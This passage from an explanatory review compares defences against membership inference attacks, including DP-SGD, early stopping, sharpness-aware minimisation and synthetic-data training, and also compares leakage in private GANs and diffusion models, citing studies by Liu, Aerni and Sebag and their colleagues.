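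Izzo and colleagues themselves point out that such a definition permits an algorithm to publish some training records in full. If an algorithm publishes each record with a probability of 1%, an attacker who answers "member" only for published records is right about 50.5% of the time, so the algorithm passes with $\eta=0.005$. Trained on the medical records of 10,000 patients, it would publish about 100 complete records. Differential privacy rules this out unless δ is at least 0.01, far above the recommended values. Practical membership privacy with $\delta=0$ also rules it out, because a published record could only have come from a member.

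### Regularisation as a substitute

If large privacy budgets guarantee almost nothing, a developer might ask whether DP-SGD is worth using. Liu, Oya and Kerschbaum (2021) argue in *Generalization Techniques Empirically Outperform Differential Privacy against Membership Inference* that ordinary measures against overfitting protect better against membership inference. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR photographs and attacked every version saved during training to compare methods at equal accuracy.

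On CIFAR-100, adding more noise reduced leakage, but stopping training earlier without noise gave at least as much protection for the same accuracy. The best DP-SGD setting clipped gradients and added no noise, which provides no differential privacy. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser that looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss, did better still when combined with clipping. On CIFAR-10, DP-SGD at $\varepsilon=3$ made the attack no better than guessing, with a model accuracy of about 86%, and SAM again gave a better trade-off between accuracy and leakage.

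The noisy CIFAR-100 networks had an ε between about 7,000 and 186,000, so neither method in this comparison has a useful guarantee. The comparison is still fair for a developer who wants only practical protection. The attacks are a more serious problem, because Liu and colleagues used the loss threshold and a one-shadow-model version of Shokri's attack and scored both by their average error, which is a poor measure of the risk to the most exposed patients.

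They looked for exposed records and reported that DP-SGD left more members exposed than SAM. But they counted a record as exposed if the threshold attack classified it correctly in all ten runs. An easy photograph that is always in the training data will have a low loss in every run, so the attack will correctly classify it as a member each time, even if training on it made no difference. Roughly 40% to 90% of records met this definition in their plots, which is far too many for a measure of outliers.

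Aerni and colleagues show that an attack's average success can hide severe leakage about individuals. In their extreme example, a "defence" reveals whether one particular person is in the training data and nothing else. That person has no privacy, but in a dataset of 50,000 the attack's overall success is barely better than guessing. Real networks have a milder version of this problem. Using 20,000 networks trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, they measured LiRA's success on each photograph separately. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 4% of members overall, but it identified the most exposed photograph 99.9% of the time.

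Training 20,000 networks is impractical for most developers. Aerni and colleagues instead planted 500 mislabelled photographs and trained 64 networks, and their result nearly matched the one for the most exposed photograph. They then tested five defences, choosing the attack and the planted photographs to suit each one. Measured leakage rose by factors of 2 to more than 50. The attack found 72.2% of the planted records against a defence that trains the final network only on synthetic images, which had looked like one of the safest. Another defence, SELENA, trains the final network to match, for each record, the answers of networks that never saw that record. It failed when a mislabelled photograph had a correctly labelled duplicate, because the wrong label leaked through the duplicate.

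At similar accuracy, DP-SGD leaked less than any of the five other defences. Aerni and colleagues tuned it for accuracy and let ε grow as large as necessary. At 91% accuracy ε exceeded $10^8$, but defences with similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much as DP-SGD. At 88%, with ε above 3,000, the best of the five leaked ten times as much. Two of the defences reached 92% to 93%, which DP-SGD could not match without losing its protection too. The researchers suggest that a network this accurate may have to memorise rare photographs, as Feldman's theory predicts.

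These results don't directly refute Liu and colleagues, because the five defences did not include early stopping or SAM. Liu and colleagues also used plain DP-SGD with batches of 32, whereas Aerni and colleagues added several refinements that improve accuracy. The obvious experiment would compare early stopping and SAM with a well-tuned DP-SGD on planted outliers.

Until someone reports that experiment, the case for using regularisation is good for reducing average leakage, since augmentation cut LiRA's success about a hundredfold, but weak for protecting unusual patients. DP-SGD has an advantage for these patients even when ε is large, because it still limits every record's influence on the model. A hospital can also combine DP-SGD with regularisation.

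### GANs and diffusion models

Two kinds of model trained with the same privacy budget can leak different amounts. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of image generator trained on handwritten digits. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish them from real ones. Only the discriminator sees the training data, so only it needs DP-SGD. A diffusion model learns directly from the training images by removing noise added to them.

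The table gives the probability that the attack scores a member above a non-member; guessing would give 0.50. Fréchet inception distance measures image quality, and lower is better. The adaptive GAN adjusts how often the discriminator trains.

| ε | GAN: attack | Adaptive GAN: attack | Diffusion: attack | GAN: quality | Adaptive GAN: quality | Diffusion: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.74 | – | 0.75 | 5.1 | – | 3.1 |
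| 10 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 39.7 | 18.6 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 101.8 | 34.1 | 30.2 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 183.2 | 73.2 | 72.9 |

At $\varepsilon=10$ the attack has some success against the diffusion model and almost none against the GANs. The GANs' worse images explain part of this, since a generator that has learned little about its training data can't leak much of it. But the adaptive GAN's images were nearly as good as the diffusion model's, and it leaked no more than the ordinary GAN.

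Sebag and colleagues attribute the difference to stability. The diffusion model's loss gives a large weight to images with very little noise, so a small change in the parameters can greatly change the loss on a training image. They prove an upper bound on advantage for each kind of model, and the bound for diffusion models is much higher, though this doesn't prove that they leak more. Neither bound includes the amount of noise that DP-SGD adds, so the theory can't explain why leakage falls as ε does.

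The experiment used only one simple dataset, and the attacks differed by model type: LiRA on the diffusion model's loss, and a classifier trained on the discriminator's scores for the GANs. A better attack on GANs might narrow the gap. Even so, the diffusion model at $\varepsilon=5$ leaked more in these tests than either GAN at $\varepsilon=10$, so a developer who chose by budget alone would have picked the model that leaked more.
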